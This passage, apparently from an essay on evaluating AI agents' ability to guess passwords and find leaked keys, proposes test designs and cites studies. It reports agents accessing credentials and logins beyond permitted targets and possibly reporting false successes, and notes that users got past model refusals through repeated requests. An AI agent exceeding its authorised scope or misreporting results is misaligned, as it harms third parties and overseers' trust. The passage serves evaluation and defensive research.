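In the original example, 8 of the agent's 12 intrusions could have happened with the scanner alone, and the mirror comparison fits those. The other 4 also depended on the companies' mistakes, but those mistakes would not have led to intrusions without the agent. The SC Media commentary partly concedes this when it says that AI mostly changes how fast attackers can discover and use a weakness. It cites a Google report of attackers who took over a cloud resource, then built and ran an agent-assisted search for credentials in under six hours.

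Defenders can use agents too. In contests where agents both attacked and defended, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found no significant advantage for the attackers when the defenders also had to meet realistic operating conditions. But the defenders in those contests all had an agent working for them, while many companies never search for their own leaked keys.

Even a company that knows about a leak may not act. GitGuardian and Google sent more than 4,000 alerts to 600 organisations about leaked cryptographic keys, and fewer than 10% replied. An attacker can use a key immediately, while its owner first has to find every program that depends on it and replace the key without breaking anything. Better search for leaked keys therefore probably helps attackers more than defenders, unless companies also get faster at replacing them.

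### A better test

A test of credential guessing should use passwords that real people might choose. A tester could ask office workers to set up accounts as the staff of fictional firms, without telling them that anyone will try to guess the passwords, and explain the purpose afterwards. This would reduce the planted-answer problem, because nobody would be choosing a password for an agent to guess, although people playing a role may be less careful than people protecting their own work. Some of the fictional firms should reject common passwords, as NIST requires, and others should accept them.

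Many of the firms in the test should have no credential to find, so that the tester can see how long an agent keeps trying and whether it reports successes that never happened. Matching the real share of companies with a findable credential would make the test very large, so the tester can instead give half the firms one and apply the real share afterwards.

The test should also give the agent realistic freedom to choose what to look at. Irregular and the security company Wiz found that agents were highly proficient when directed at a particular target, but that their results changed in a more realistic set-up with less direction. For example, an agent that receives a list of firms should have to find the login pages itself.

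Most logins in the test should limit failed attempts. Some firms could allow five failures, some 100, and a few could set no limit. The tester should report the share of accounts the agent has broken into after 1, 10 and 100 guesses. Each run needs either new firms or a failure count that carries over from the previous run. The tester should also count the legitimate users the agent locks out.

The tester should run an ordinary script against the same firms under the same limits, using a list of popular passwords and a standard scanner for keys. The tester should record which credentials the script and the agent each found, as well as the totals. The difference between their results is the agent's uplift over existing tools, and it may be much smaller than the agent's score.

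The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of firms tested. If an agent finds 12 of 20 credentials, its score is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. In the example, that means between 8 and 16 intrusions, compared with the scanner's 8. The tester would need about 95 firms with credentials for the agent and another 95 for the script to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 60% from one of 40%, though probably fewer if both attempt the same firms. A score of zero should also be reported with an interval, because an agent that guesses none of 100 passwords could still have a true success rate of 3%.

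Running a test repeatedly on one firm can't replace testing on a variety of firms. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a student pilot study at Stanford, Ho tested four models on a business website and a simulated water-treatment plant. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of the 11 known weaknesses on the website but only 2 of 10 at the plant. Ho warns against treating the results as a ranking, because a model's score depended too much on the scenario.

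A test result should also state how much computing power the model was allowed to use. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance on its cyber ranges rose logarithmically with computing power, so each doubling of the budget added about the same amount. Performance had not levelled off at the largest budget tested.

To measure how often defenders notice, the tester can plant decoys, such as fake keys that raise an alarm when anyone tries them. If an agent finds 60% of the real credentials but sets off an alarm first at half of the firms where it finds them, only 30% of the credentials let it in without an earlier alarm. Sperisen and colleagues go further and call for tests with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

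Fictional firms need names and addresses that can't lead an agent to real firms. Internet standards reserve a few address endings, such as .test and .example, which no company can register. Test designers also need to check the firm's name against company registers and web search results, because an agent may search for the name instead of using the address.

Reserved addresses make refusals harder to measure, because models often judge a target by its address. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) put harmless practice servers behind the addresses of real websites in a closed set-up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to attack any of them, but it never refused in tests built on copies or live pages of real websites with planted flaws. Of 800 runs of those tests across eight models, only 18 ended with a model refusing after checking what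 kind of system it faced. A tester could therefore measure skill on reserved addresses and test refusals separately, using realistic addresses in a sealed network.

Refusals should be counted separately because they can hide a model's skill. If a model refuses in 40 of 100 runs and gets in on 30 of the other 60, its overall success rate is 30%, but its success rate when it tries is 50%. A persistent attacker may get closer to 50%. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those participants needed at least three follow-up requests, so refusals slowed people down without always stopping them.

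Logins outside the permitted targets need a separate count because they are evidence of poor control and should not change the skill score. Ho's study similarly separated skill from control. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, the best of the four models at finding weaknesses on the website, also viewed pages containing credentials 33 times, while the two models that found almost nothing never did.

For logins outside the test, the tester should record attempts as well as successes, to supply the denominator missing from the 2026 incidents. A network that blocks outside connections and logs each blocked attempt would put no one's systems at risk. It would show how often agents try to leave the test, but not whether they would have got into an outside system.

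Agents can also be tested on consenting companies instead of fictional ones, so that the passwords and defenders are real. Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* reports that an agent called ARTEMIS worked for ten hours without human oversight in a well-protected real network and found critical weaknesses. Repeating such a test at many companies, and recording where each credential came from, would give a direct estimate of how often agents get in by guessing or finding one. Companies that volunteer are probably more careful than average, so the estimate would tend to be too low.
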